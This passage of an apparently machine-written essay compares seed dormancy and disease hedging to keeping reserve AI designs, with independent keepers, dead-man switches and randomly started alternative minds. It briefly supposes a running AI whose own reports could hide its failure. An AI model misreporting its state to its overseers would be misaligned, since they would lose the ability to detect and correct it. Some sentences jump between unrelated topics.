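Requiring two out of three does well on both counts. But copies of the running design would not fail independently, so at least two of the keepers would need to be something else, such as minds of other designs, people, or simple machines that release the reserve when they stop receiving a regular signal. They would also need their own power and access to information, because keepers who learned about the running design only from its own reports might never find out that it had failed. The University of Wisconsin–Madison credits the quick diagnosis of the corn disease to the openness of some seed companies.

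Dormant seeds avoid the problem of release. The seeds that Cohen's desert plant leaves in the soil are a reserve because they do nothing in the current season, and they are also a hedge because a fraction of them germinates every year without any signal that the plants above ground have failed. Disease can favour dormancy, as drought can. *Host-parasite coevolution can promote the evolution of seed banking* models plants and parasites that evolve in response to each other. In the model, plants evolve dormant seeds if the disease is severe or if resistance to it greatly reduces fitness. Dormancy may also hide individuals from their enemies, and Georgia Tech's *Bacteria phage coevolution seed bank* describes a study of how such a refuge affects the evolution of both sides.

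A civilization could copy the seeds by starting up a few stored designs at random times and giving each a small, isolated job. Each release would also test the design, and some alternative minds would usually be running when a shock came, even if no one had recognized the shock. In ordinary years, most of them would do their jobs worse than the standard design would.
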